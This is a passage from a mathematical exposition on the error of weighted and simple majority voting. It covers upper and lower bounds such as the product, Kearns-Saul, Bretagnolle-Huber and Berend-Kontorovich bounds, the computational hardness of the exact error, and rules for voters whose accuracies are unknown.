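The outer two can be compared using the convexity of D(1/2‖p). This function equals −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) − ln 2, and it is convex because its second derivative, 1/(2p²) + 1/(2(1 − p)²), is always positive. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the voters is at least its value at their average accuracy. For example, twenty voters at 0.9 and twenty at 0.5 have an average exponent of 0.255, while forty voters at 0.7 have an exponent of 0.087.

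The second derivative is at least 4, so the average of the exponents exceeds the exponent of the average voter by at least twice the variance of the accuracies. In the example committee that variance is 0.02, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.04. The actual gain is 0.081, because the curve is much steeper near accuracy 0.9.

J falls in between because the Markov bound for a simple majority, a product of factors of the form p_i t + (1 − p_i)/t, uses a single t for the whole group. In the example committee, the best shared value is 0.621, while the best values for the individual members are 0.333, 0.5, 0.655, 0.816 and 1. The best value for voter i is t = √((1 − p_i)/p_i), which reduces the factor to 2√(p_i(1 − p_i)), the same factor as in the product bound. Log-odds weights give each voter their own best value, because a correct vote with weight w_i multiplies the Markov quantity by e^(−w_i/2),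 which equals √((1 − p_i)/p_i). A shared value can't do better than individual ones, so J is at most the average of the D(1/2‖p_i). Gao and colleagues note that the two are equal only when all voters are equally accurate, in which case (for accuracies above 1/2) the weighted rule is a simple majority.

Gao and colleagues also prove that the average of the D(1/2‖p_i) is the exact error exponent of the log-odds rule, so no rule has a larger one. They assume that the largest of the |ln p_i| and |ln(1 − p_i)| is small compared with the sum of the KL terms. This excludes groups in which one nearly infallible voter supplies a fixed share of the sum, and the product bound is too pessimistic for those groups. If all accuracies stay between, say, 0.05 and 0.95, the condition only requires the sum to grow without limit, and the error wouldn't tend to zero without that growth anyway.

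### Does weighting matter in a large group?

Grofman and colleagues suggest, citing unpublished work in progress, that optimal weights improve little on a simple majority, especially in large groups. In a group of 100 voters, twenty with each of the example committee's accuracies, a simple majority errs with probability 0.000008, while the product bound on the weighted rule's error probability is 0.000000025. The difference is negligible for a single decision, but over a hundred million image labels, a simple majority would make about 800 errors on average and the weighted rule fewer than three.

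If the mix of accuracies stays the same as the group grows, the ratio of the simple majority's error to the weighted rule's error grows exponentially with group size. The error exponent is 0.168 for the weighted rule and 0.098 for the simple majority, so the weighted rule needs about 42% fewer voters to reach a very small target error.

The suggestion is wrong when the weighted rule becomes reliable but the simple majority never does, as with edges of c/√i or a few infallible experts among many voters who guess at random. (For edges of c/√i, the bound ½ exp(−2Σγ_i²) follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to each voter separately in the product bound.) Weighting matters least in a large group of similar voters who are all clearly better than chance, which may be the case Grofman and colleagues had in mind.

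### Where Hoeffding's inequality breaks down

Berend and Kontorovich derived a bound for the optimal rule differently, starting from the committee potential Φ = Σ γ_i w_i. This is the expected weight of the correct votes minus half the total weight, and it equals 1.50 for the example committee. The group errs when the weight of the correct votes falls short of its expected value by Φ or more.

The usual tool for such a shortfall is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

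group error ≤ exp(−2Φ²/Σ w_i²).

The Hoeffding bound for the example committee is 0.552. If the best member's accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.999999, the true error falls to one in a million, but the bound rises slightly, to 0.556.

| | Example committee | Best member at 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| True error with log-odds weights | 0.088 | 0.000001 |
| Product bound | 0.216 | 0.0007 |
| exp(−Φ/2) | 0.471 | 0.023 |
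| Hoeffding bound | 0.552 | 0.556 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a weak bound here because it uses only the range of each weighted vote, in effect treating every vote as if it varied as much as a fair coin. A nearly perfect voter's huge weight gives the weighted vote a huge range, even though the vote hardly ever varies. As one voter's weight comes to dominate the rest, Φ approaches w_1/2, the exponent approaches 1/2, and the bound stays near e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Berend and Kontorovich add that Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities, which refine Hoeffding's, have a similar weakness.

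Other weights don't help much. For any weights a_i, Hoeffding's exponent is 2(Σ γ_i a_i)²/Σ a_i². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most 2Σγ_i², with equality when the weights are proportional to the edges γ_i. So no voter, however accurate, can add more than 1/2 to the best exponent from Hoeffding's inequality.

### The Kearns-Saul inequality

What the calculation needs is an inequality that takes account of how predictable each voter is. Score a vote as 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, so that its average score is zero. For any number t, Hoeffding's method bounds the expected value of e^(t × score) by exp(t²/8). The Kearns-Saul inequality replaces 1/8 with a number that depends on p:

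p e^(t(1 − p)) + (1 − p) e^(−tp) ≤ exp(γt²/(2w)).

The coefficient γ/(2w) is 1/8 at p = 1/2 (as a limit, since γ and w are both zero there), 0.091 at p = 0.9, 0.053 at p = 0.99, and 0.018 at p = 0.999999. Raginsky and Sason state in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) that the resulting bound improves on Hoeffding's unless every p_i is 1/2, when the two coincide.

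With this inequality, the bound takes only a few lines. By Markov's inequality, for any s > 0, the probability of a shortfall of at least Φ is at most e^(−sΦ) times the expected value of e^(s × shortfall). Voter i's part of that expected value is the left side of the Kearns-Saul inequality at t = −s w_i, so it is at most

exp(γ_i s² w_i²/(2w_i)) = exp(½ s² γ_i w_i).

One power of w_i cancels, and so a large weight no longer does the damage it does in Hoeffding's bound. Multiplying over the voters gives

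group error ≤ exp(½s²Φ − sΦ),

and the best choice, s = 1, gives exp(−Φ/2). This holds even if ties count as wrong.

The argument also works for weights a_i other than the log-odds, and gives the exponent (Σ γ_i a_i)²/(2Σ γ_i a_i²/w_i). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is largest when a_i = w_i. Choosing the weights that minimize the Kearns-Saul bound therefore gives the optimal weights, while doing the same with Hoeffding's bound gives the edges. With equal weights, the formula gives a bound of 0.643 for the simple majority of the example committee. This is slightly better than the KL bound of 0.647 and requires no search for the best t.

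Kearns and Saul published the inequality in 1998, and it proved useful for analysing inference in neural networks. Berend and Kontorovich needed it in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) to study the total probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample. They could not complete the proof that Kearns and Saul had sketched and found no other in the literature, so they supplied their own. Raginsky then found a proof based on information theory, and Schlemm completed the sketched proof in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (2014).

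The shortest proof is Saul's own, from 2014. It uses the function f(x) = ln cosh(½√x), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The logarithm of the left side of the inequality equals

f((t + w)²) − f(w²) − γt.

The function f is concave for positive x, so its graph lies below its tangent at x = w², which has slope γ/(2w). Therefore f((t + w)²) − f(w²) is at most γ/(2w) times (t + w)² − w². This product equals γt²/(2w) + γt, and subtracting γt leaves the exponent in the Kearns-Saul inequality.

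The tangent touches the graph when (t + w)² = w², that is, at t = 0 and t = −2w. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) describes the second point in terms of reweighting, which multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(t × score) and rescales. At t = −2w, this swaps the probabilities of the two outcomes, so an accuracy of 0.9 becomes 0.1. The voting bound uses the inequality at the halfway point, t = −w, where each outcome has reweighted probability 1/2. The bound exp(−Φ/2) is weaker than the product bound because the inequality is not exact there.

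### Ranking the three bounds

At s = 1, the Markov step can be worked out exactly instead of with the Kearns-Saul inequality. Voter i's factor, including the share of e^(−Φ) that belongs to this voter, is then 2√(p_i(1 − p_i)), and the result is the product bound without its ½. For a single voter, the Kearns-Saul inequality therefore amounts to the claim that ½γw ≤ D(1/2‖p). Pinsker's inequality gives the weaker exponent 2γ². The full ranking is

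2γ² ≤ ½γw ≤ D(1/2‖p),

and it has an elementary proof by power series. Write x = 4γ². The weight is w = ln((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and the standard series ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)) = 2(y + y³/3 + y⁵/5 + …) with y = 2γ gives the middle line below. The last line is the series for −½ ln(1 − x).

- 2γ² = x/2
- ½γw = x/2 + x²/6 + x³/10 + x⁴/14 + …
- D(1/2‖p) = x/2 + x²/4 + x³/6 + x⁴/8 + …

Both series start with Pinsker's exponent, and none of their terms are negative. The kth term is x^k/(4k − 2) in the middle series and x^k/(2k) in the last, which is at least as large because 2k ≤ 4k − 2. This proves the ranking for every accuracy strictly between 0 and 1, including those below 1/2.

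| Accuracy | 2γ² | ½γw | D(1/2‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0200 | 0.0203 | 0.0204 |
| 0.7 | 0.0800 | 0.0847 | 0.0872 |
| 0.8 | 0.1800 | 0.2079 | 0.2231 |
| 0.9 | 0.3200 | 0.4394 | 0.5108 |
| 0.99 | 0.4802 | 1.1258 | 1.6145 |

The inequality ½γw ≤ D(1/2‖p) is a special case of a refined Pinsker inequality that Ordentlich and Weinberger proved in 2005. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives an elementary proof of the refined inequality and describes the Kearns-Saul inequality as its dual. The refinement replaces the constant 2 in D(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)² with a number that depends on b and is never less than 2. When a is 1/2 and b is the accuracy p, that number is w/(2γ), which is 2.75 at accuracy 0.9. Multiplying w/(2γ) by (a − b)², which is γ², gives ½γw.

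The product bound is the sharpest of the three, so when a coin settles ties, the other two also hold with its factor of ½. For the example committee, the bounds are then 0.274 from Pinsker's inequality, 0.236 from the potential and 0.216 from the product, while the true error is 0.088. Halving Berend and Kontorovich's bound lowers it from 0.471 to 0.236, which closes most of the gap between it and the product bound.

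The potential Φ is always within a factor of two of the exponent of the product bound. Since 4k − 2 is less than twice 2k, each term of the last series is less than twice the corresponding term of the middle one, so D(1/2‖p) is at most γw. Summing over the voters, the total of the KL terms lies between Φ/2 and Φ. The ratio of this total to Φ is close to 1/2 when every voter is close to guessing at random, and it approaches 1 when every voter is almost always right.

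## What is the smallest error any voting rule can reach?

The bounds so far are upper bounds on the optimal rule's error, so they can guarantee that a group meets a target error but can't rule it out. For example, if each voter has accuracy 0.51 and the target is an error of at most 10%, the product bound shows that 8,046 voters are enough. It doesn't show whether 500 would be enough with a better rule, or whether the votes contain too little information for that. A lower bound on the optimal rule's error applies to every rule. The one derived below shows that at least 2,554 voters are necessary; the actual minimum is about 4,100.

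### The error as a distance between two distributions

Let P be the distribution of the yes and no votes when yes is correct, and Q their distribution when no is correct. Voter i votes yes with probability p_i under P and 1 − p_i under Q, so Q is P with right and wrong exchanged. Any rule is defined by the set E of vote patterns for which it answers yes. With both answers equally likely, it is right with probability

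½P(E) + ½(1 − Q(E)) = ½(1 + P(E) − Q(E)).

The largest possible value of P(E) − Q(E) is the total variation distance between P and Q, so

smallest possible error = ½(1 − total variation distance).

This is the earlier sum ½ Σ min(P, Q) in another form. It again assumes that a coin flip settles ties, but the lower bounds that follow hold under either convention. For the example committee, the distance is 0.824 and the error is 0.088.

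The KL divergence between P and Q is much easier to compute than the distance, because it adds up over independent voters. Voter i contributes

D(p_i‖1 − p_i) = (2p_i − 1) · ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = 2γ_i w_i,

and the sum over all voters is 2Φ. The committee potential is therefore half a KL divergence, Φ = ½D(P‖Q), an observation that Berend and Kontorovich credit to an anonymous referee. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2) = √Φ, which gives

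group error ≥ ½(1 − √Φ).

Pinsker's inequality, used earlier with the two-coin divergence D(1/2‖p̄) to bound the error of a simple majority from above, also gives a lower bound on the error of every rule. When applied to whole patterns of votes, it limits how much their probabilities can differ between the two possible answers. If the probabilities are similar, every rule must often be wrong.

The lower bound is close to the true error for weak groups. A single voter with accuracy 0.6 has Φ = 0.0405, which gives a bound of 0.399, and the true error is 0.4. At accuracy 0.8 the bound is 0.178 and the true error is 0.2, but at 0.9 the bound is only 0.031 and the true error is 0.1. Once Φ reaches 1, the bound is zero or negative and therefore useless. This happens for one voter with accuracy of about 0.917, or for 25 voters with accuracy 0.6, whose majority vote is still wrong with probability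 0.15. The bound is also useless for the example committee, which has Φ = 1.50.

### The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality

Bretagnolle and Huber published an inequality in 1978 that stays informative for any finite divergence:

total variation distance ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(P‖Q))).

*On f-Divergences* (2018) describes it as a counterpart to Pinsker's inequality and notes its use in proving lower bounds on statistical risk. With D(P‖Q) = 2Φ it becomes

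group error ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − e^(−2Φ))) ≥ ¼e^(−2Φ),

where the last step uses √(1 − x) ≤ 1 − x/2. For the example committee this gives 0.012.

The proof takes two steps. Let B be the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all patterns x, which measures how much the two distributions overlap. For independent voters it equals the product of the factors 2√(p_i(1 − p_i)), so the product bound is B/2. Now write |P(x) − Q(x)| as |√P(x) − √Q(x)| times (√P(x) + √Q(x)). The squares of these two factors sum to 2 − 2B and 2 + 2B, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the total variation distance is at most

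½√((2 − 2B)(2 + 2B)) = √(1 − B²).

The second step uses the fact that B is the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) when x is drawn from P. The logarithm of this quantity averages −½D(P‖Q) = −Φ, so B is at least e^(−Φ) by Jensen's inequality. Substituting e^(−Φ) for B gives the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality.

In the voting problem the second step is a pure loss, because B has a simple exact formula. Stopping after the first step gives the overlap bound,

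group error ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − B²)),

which is 0.049 for the committee, four times the Bretagnolle-Huber value. Smirnov (2026), in *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants*, uses the same step for pairs of distributions that mirror each other as P and Q do here. For a single voter the overlap bound is exact, since √(1 − 4p(1 − p)) = 2p − 1 when p is at least 1/2. It is also the bound that requires 2,554 voters at accuracy 0.51. Because ½(1 − √(1 − B²)) is at least B²/4, the optimal error always lies between B²/4 and B/2.

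The constant in ¼e^(−2Φ) can also be raised from 0.25 to 0.346. *Fano's inequality for random variables* proves that 1 minus the total variation distance is at least e^(−1/e) · exp(−D(P‖Q)), so the error is at least 0.346 · e^(−2Φ), or 0.017 for the committee. The square-root form is better for small Φ.

### Berend and Kontorovich's lower bound

Berend and Kontorovich's main theorem pairs the upper bound exp(−Φ/2) with a lower bound that they derived without the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality:

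group error ≥ 3 / (4(1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ))).

The proof uses the weighted margin, the total weight of the right votes minus that of the wrong ones. Its average is 2Φ and its variance is 4 Σ p_i(1 − p_i)w_i². By calculus, p_i(1 − p_i)w_i² is at most γ_i w_i, so the variance is at most 4Φ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the margin lies within 4√Φ of its average with probability at least 3/4.

A pattern with weighted margin s is e^s times as likely as the opposite pattern. So the likelier pattern is at most R = exp(2Φ + 4√Φ) times as likely as its opposite in a set of pairs with total probability at least 3/4. In each of these pairs, the optimal rule errs on the less likely pattern, which has at least 1/(1 + R) of the pair's probability. Summing over the pairs proves the theorem.

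For the example committee the result is 0.0003, about 300 times too small. Chebyshev's inequality allows for margins up to 7.92, but the committee's margin is at most 4.84, when everybody is right. No pattern is more than 126 times as likely as its opposite, and this fact alone gives a better bound, 1/127 or 0.008. Berend and Kontorovich remark that one can vary the number of standard deviations in the proof, and taking 1.3 instead of two raises the bound to 0.0008. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound is better for every value of Φ and has a shorter proof.

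### Bounds with the right exponent

As the group grows, all the lower bounds above fall much faster than the smallest achievable error. The product bound B/2 has the exact error exponent, but the overlap bound behaves like B²/4, so its exponent is twice the correct value. A better lower bound has to use B to the first power.

Kontorovich and Avital do this with the identity min(u, v) = √(uv) · exp(−½|ln(u/v)|). Applied to P(x) and Q(x), it turns the exact error into

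group error = ½B × the average of exp(−½|S|),

where S is the weighted margin when every vote is a fair coin toss. The product bound replaces this average with 1. For a lower bound, Jensen's inequality shows that the average is at least exp(−½ · average of |S|). The average of |S| is in turn at most its root mean square, √(Σ w_i²), because the coin tosses are independent and S averages zero. Therefore

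group error ≥ ½B · exp(−½√(Σ w_i²)).

For the committee, the lower bound is 0.054, compared with a true value of 0.088. Jensen's inequality lowers the estimate to 0.068, and using the root mean square lowers it to 0.054. If the accuracies stay away from 0 and 1, √(Σ w_i²) grows only like √n, while −ln B grows in proportion to n unless the accuracies approach 1/2. The lower bound then has the same exponent as the upper bound.

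Two earlier bounds have the same form. Gao and colleagues' bound is ¼B · exp(−√(Σ w_i²)). Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, in *On the efficiency of data collection for multiple Naïve Bayes classifiers* (2019), raise the constant to 0.36 and halve the exponent. Their proof uses half the correct range in Hoeffding's inequality and fails when the range is corrected. Their bound still holds because Kontorovich and Avital's lower bound is larger.

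The table compares the bounds for the example committee and for 100 voters, twenty with each of its accuracies.

| | 5 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, ½(1 − √Φ) | none | none |
| Berend and Kontorovich | 0.0003 | 2 × 10^(−36) |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.007 | 5 × 10^(−14) |
| Bretagnolle-Huber | 0.012 | 2 × 10^(−27) |
| Manino and colleagues | 0.039 | 4 × 10^(−11) |
| Overlap bound | 0.049 | 6 × 10^(−16) |
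| Kontorovich and Avital | 0.054 | 5 × 10^(−11) |
| True error, optimal rule | 0.088 | 3 × 10^(−9) |
| Product bound (upper) | 0.216 | 2.5 × 10^(−8) |

The true error for 100 voters is an estimate from the exact formula. With many voters, S is roughly normal, so the average of exp(−½|S|) is about 1.6/√(Σ w_i²), or 0.13 here. The correction to the product bound is therefore of order 1/√n, and the factor exp(−½√(Σ w_i²)) overstates this correction.

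Kontorovich and Avital also point out that their bound, which is exact for a single voter, can be far too low for two. If both voters have accuracy 0.99, the smallest possible error probability is 0.01, because the second voter can't improve on the first, but the bound is 0.0008.

### Why the potential alone can't close the gap

Berend and Kontorovich's upper bound falls like e^(−Φ/2) and their lower bound roughly like e^(−2Φ), the fourth power of the first. Better proofs can't remove this gap, because groups with the same potential can have very different errors:

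- One voter with accuracy 0.9999 has Φ = 4.60 and errs with probability 0.0001, which is almost exactly e^(−2Φ).
- A group of 113 voters with accuracy 0.6 has nearly the same potential, Φ = 4.58, and errs with probability 0.016.

These two groups illustrate the two extreme cases in Berend and Kontorovich's paper. As a single voter's accuracy p approaches 1, e^(−2Φ) = ((1 − p)/p)^(2p−1) approaches the true error 1 − p. For identical voters the error behaves like B, which is close to e^(−Φ/2) when their accuracy is barely above 1/2. No formula in Φ alone can be accurate in both cases. The bounds that use B and Σ w_i² avoid this problem because both quantities differ between the groups. For example, B is 0.02 for the single voter and 0.10 for the 113 voters.

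### When accuracy depends on the answer

The total variation formula also covers voters who are better at recognising one answer than the other, like the radiologist in the previous section. Let π_i be the average of voter i's two accuracies. We can take π_i to be at least 1/2 by reversing the voter's votes if necessary. If yes has prior probability θ, Kontorovich and Avital's general lower bound simplifies to

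group error ≥ min(θ, 1 − θ) · ∏ 2(1 − π_i).

A voter with accuracy 0.9 on both answers behaves exactly like someone who knows the answer 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. In general, voter i behaves like someone who guesses without any information with probability 2(1 − π_i). The probability that every voter is guessing is ∏ 2(1 − π_i), and in that case no rule can do better than to pick the answer that was likelier beforehand. For the example committee with equal priors, the error is therefore at least ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.019.

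This is weaker than the 0.054 from the bound for symmetric voters, but that bound fails when accuracy depends on the answer. For example, two doctors who never miss a tumour and raise a false alarm for 2% of healthy patients have an average accuracy of 0.99. The best rule is to diagnose a tumour only if both report one, which is wrong for 0.04% of healthy patients, so with equal priors the error is 0.0002. The symmetric formula would put the error at 0.0008 or more, while the general bound gives the exact error, ½ × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Two doctors who are 99% accurate on both answers have a much larger error, 0.01. The first pair does better because their only mistakes are false alarms, so a single "no tumour" is conclusive.

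For symmetric voters with an unequal prior, Kontorovich and Avital replace the ½ in their bound with min(θ, 1 − θ). A better bound follows from a result that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues prove in *On Optimality of Jury Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2015). Under the optimal rule, a prior probability of θ has the same effect as an extra voter with accuracy θ. If one answer has prior probability 0.9, the example committee errs with probability 0.046. Replacing the ½ gives a lower bound of 0.011, while keeping the ½ and adding a sixth voter with accuracy 0.9 gives 0.022.

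### How hard is the exact value?

There is good evidence that no fast method can replace the exact sum over 2^n patterns. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, show that computing the total variation distance exactly for two arbitrary groups of independent coins is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The KL divergence and B are easier because one can compute them voter by voter.

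Their theorem doesn't settle the voting problem, because their hard cases compare a group of biased coins with a group of almost entirely fair ones, while the voting problem compares a group with its own mirror image. Zheng and colleagues treat the voting problem directly and prove that computing the optimal rule's accuracy is NP-hard, so a fast exact method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum, as the voters' weights are when a weighted vote is tied.

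Approximation is much easier. Zheng and colleagues round each log-odds weight to a multiple of a small step. Many patterns of votes then have the same total weight, so a computer can add the voters one at a time, as it does for a simple majority. The number of operations grows like n³, and the computed accuracy is off by less than 0.01 if the steps are fine enough. That is accurate enough for a panel that errs 9% of the time, but not for the group of 100, whose error is 3 × 10^(−9).

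The general algorithms for total variation distance have the same weakness. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives a fast randomized method with a small relative error. A deterministic method followed in 2024, and a linear-time randomized method in 2026. All three approximate the distance, but the group error depends on 1 minus the distance. Knowing the committee's distance of 0.824 to within 1% places the committee's error between 0.084 and 0.092. For the group of 100, the distance differs from 1 by only 6 × 10^(−9), so a relative error of 1% in the distance is too large to estimate the group error. Kontorovich and Avital ask how much computational hardness also contributes to the gaps between their upper and lower bounds.

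### Formulas from 2026

In September 2026, Smirnov and, independently, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, found simple formulas that give the distance up to a constant factor. The formula of Avital and colleagues also covers reports that are richer than a yes or no. For voters who are equally accurate on both answers, Smirnov's argument shows that the distance is at most 2√(Σγ_i²), and at least a fixed fraction of this or of 1, whichever is smaller. Half the distance is the amount by which the best rule beats a coin toss, so

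1/2 − group error ≤ √(Σγ_i²).

This bound is most useful for weak groups, where the error exponent gives little information. A hundred voters with accuracy 0.51 have √(Σγ_i²) = 0.1, the same as one voter with accuracy 0.6. No rule can therefore bring their error below 0.4, and a simple majority has an error of about 0.42. Such a group needs about four times as many members to double a small advantage over a coin toss. The bound is never worse than Pinsker's ½(1 − √Φ), because γ_i w_i is at least 4γ_i².

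In *A homogenization principle for total variation*, Kontorovich (2026) compares a mixed group with one whose members all have the mixed group's average behaviour. The distance for the mixed group is always more than 0.1489 times the distance for the averaged one. This result matters when accuracy depends on the answer. When it doesn't and the number of voters is odd, Boland and Proschan's theorem already implies the stronger result that the optimal rule does at least as well with the mixed group. No such inequality holds in the other direction. Suppose one voter votes yes with probability 0.5 if yes is correct and 0.6 if no is correct, and another does so with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Two average voters would each vote yes half the time under either answer and provide no information, but the mixed pair does provide some.

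### Asking more voters only when needed

All the lower bounds for "any rule" assume that the group is fixed before voting starts. Manino and colleagues study many questions that share a pool of voters, where each new voter can go to the question most in doubt, the one whose weighted margin is closest to zero. Clear questions then stop receiving votes early, which leaves more votes for the contested ones.

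Each vote moves the margin towards the correct answer by 2γ_i w_i on average, and a margin of size s leaves an error of about e^(−s). The exponent per vote is therefore the average of 2γ_i w_i. Manino and colleagues show that this is at least twice the exponent when every question gets the same number of votes. With the example committee's mix of accuracies, the exponent is 0.60 instead of 0.17. The result assumes a very large number of questions, but in their simulations ten questions were enough to cut the error tenfold, with an average of twenty votes per question.

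## What can be guaranteed when the accuracies are unknown?

The log-odds rule requires every voter's accuracy, which in practice nobody knows exactly. Bounding the error of a simple majority requires only a lower limit L on the average accuracy p̄, because the error bounds fall as p̄ rises. If p̄ ≥ L > 1/2, the group error is at most exp(−2n(L − 1/2)²).

### A guarantee from pooled records

Suppose a group of 25 voters has five with each of the example committee's accuracies. Each voter has answered 20 past questions whose correct answers are now known, and 350 of the 500 answers were right. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit, the usual one for a success rate, is then 0.664. At that rate, 500 identical trials would give 350 or more successes with a probability of 5%.

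These 500 answers are not identical trials, because the voters differ. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove that the limit is still valid for the average success rate, provided there are at least two successes and the confidence level is at least 75%. By Hoeffding's theorem of 1956, a good record from a mixed group is at least as strong evidence as the same record from identical voters. With exactly one success the limit is slightly too high. Mattner and Tasto found that several earlier papers had missed this, and they trace the mistake to an unclear remark of Hoeffding's. (A simpler derivation of such limits appears in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022).)

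With L = 0.664 and n = 25, the Pinsker bound on the group error is 0.26 and the KL bound is 0.24. Comparing the group with identical voters gives a much tighter bound, 0.044. This is the probability that the majority errs when all 25 voters have accuracy 0.664, and any 25 voters with at least that average accuracy do at least as well. The group's true error is below 0.018.

There is a 5% risk that the record overstates the voters' accuracy by enough that L exceeds p̄. Suppose the group trusts its majority only when the error bound computed from the record is 5% or less. Then the probability that the group trusts the majority and the majority is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

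The voters should all answer the same number of past questions. If a few voters answer most of them, the pooled success rate mainly reflects those voters' accuracy, and it can lie well above p̄ if they are more accurate than average.

### Short records: weights from estimated edges

A weighted rule needs a separate estimate of each voter's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich suppose that voter i answered m_i past questions and got k_i right, which gives the estimate p̂_i = k_i/m_i. No rule based on such records is best for every list of accuracies, so they analyse several.

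Putting p̂_i straight into the log-odds formula is risky when records are short. A voter with accuracy 0.6 gets three questions out of three right with probability 0.216, and would then receive an infinite weight. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) warns of the same problem and suggests weights that are linear in the estimated accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich use such weights for short records, namely the estimated edges p̂_i − 1/2, and prove that

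group error ≤ exp(−(8/n)(Σγ_i²)²).

In the proof, voter i contributes p̂_i − 1/2, multiplied by +1/2 if the new vote is right and by −1/2 if it is wrong. The voter's record and new vote are independent, so the contribution has mean γ_i · γ_i = γ_i². Each contribution lies between −1/4 and 1/4, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the weighted vote is wrong.

The record length m_i doesn't appear in the bound, and the case of a single past question shows why. The rule then keeps the votes of those who got that question right and reverses the others, so each resulting vote is correct with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = 1/2 + 2γ_i². The bound is the Pinsker bound for a simple majority of voters with edges 2γ_i². Longer records improve the rule, but the bound doesn't reflect that improvement.

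Judging each voter by one past question can give worse results than using no past questions. In the example committee, reversing the votes of those who answered their past question wrongly changes the effective accuracies from 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.82, 0.68, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.5. The group error rises from 0.15 under a simple majority to 0.28.

When no accuracy is below 1/2, γ_i² is at most γ_i/2, so the bound for edge weights is never better than the Pinsker bound for a simple majority. For the 25 voters above, the bound is 0.49 with edge weights and 0.14 with a simple majority. Edge weights are useful when many voters are worse than chance. For example, if half the group has accuracy 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a simple majority is useless, while the bound for edge weights is exp(−0.205n).

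In general, the bound for edge weights tends to zero only if Σγ_i² grows faster than √n. When the accuracies are known, however, the error bound tends to zero whenever the committee potential Φ grows without limit.

### Long records: estimated log-odds

With enough past questions, the estimated weights ŵ_i = ln(p̂_i/(1 − p̂_i)) come close to the true log-odds weights. Berend and Kontorovich give two guarantees for the estimated weights, one in terms of the true accuracies and one that the group can calculate from its records.

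For the guarantee in terms of true accuracies, choose a small failure probability δ and a tolerance ε below both 5 and 2Φ/n. Suppose that every record satisfies

m_i · min(p_i, 1 − p_i) ≥ 3 ln(4n/δ)/ε̃², where ε̃ = (√(4ε + 1) − 1)/4.

Then all the estimated weights lie within ε of the true ones, except with probability δ. In that case the weighted margin is off by at most εn, so the rule can err only if the margin under the true weights is εn or less. Repeating the Kearns-Saul argument with this threshold gives

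group error ≤ δ + exp(−(2Φ − εn)²/(8Φ)).

As the records grow, δ and ε can shrink to zero, and the bound approaches exp(−Φ/2), the bound for known accuracies. But the condition on m_i involves the unknown accuracies, so the group can't check it. The condition also requires very long records. To bring the bound down to 10% for the 25 voters, those with accuracy 0.9 need about 93,000 past questions each.

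The guarantee based on records uses the estimated potential, Φ̂ = Σ(p̂_i − 1/2)ŵ_i. If δ is at least Σ 1/√m_i, and the estimated log-odds are used only when exp(−Φ̂/2) ≤ δ/2, then the probability of using the rule and being wrong is at most δ. The proof compares the real voters with hypothetical voters whose accuracies are exactly the estimates. When the rule is used, the hypothetical voters' error is at most exp(−Φ̂/2), and so at most δ/2. The total variation distance between the two groups' vote distributions is at most Σ|p_i − p̂_i|, which averages no more than Σ 1/(2√m_i), so it adds at most another δ/2.

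Infinite weights do not invalidate this argument. A voter with a perfect record over many questions is usually very accurate, and the term 1/√m_i accounts for the risk from short records. When the estimated potential is too small, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using edge weights instead.

For δ = 0.1, the 25 voters need 62,500 past questions each. With the pooled record, a simple majority had the same 10% guarantee after 20 questions each. The gap comes more from the proofs than from the rule, because adding up the voters' estimation errors allows for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. Berend and Kontorovich leave open whether the dependence on m_i can be improved.

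### Starting from a prior

Another approach treats the accuracies themselves as random. Suppose each p_i comes from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The best weight for voter i is then

ln((α + k_i)/(β + m_i − k_i)).

The prior has the same effect as adding α right answers and β wrong ones to a voter's record. With α = β = 1, which makes all accuracies between 0 and 1 equally likely, a voter with ten right answers out of ten gets a weight of ln 11 ≈ 2.40 instead of an infinite weight.

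Berend and Kontorovich prove that no other rule has a smaller error, averaged over the prior. Given the record, voter i's next vote is right with probability p̃_i = (α + k_i)/(α + β + m_i), and the voters are still independent. The problem is therefore the same as when the accuracies are known, with p̃_i in place of p_i, and the weight above is the log-odds of p̃_i.

They could not bound the error of this rule and posed it as an open problem, but the same argument gives a bound. For any given record, the product bound applies with the accuracies p̃_i, and one can then average it over the possible records. With α = β = 1 and ten past questions per voter, each voter contributes an average factor of 0.835, compared with 0.785 when the accuracies are known. For 20 voters, the average error is at most 1.4%, compared with at most 0.4% when the accuracies are known.

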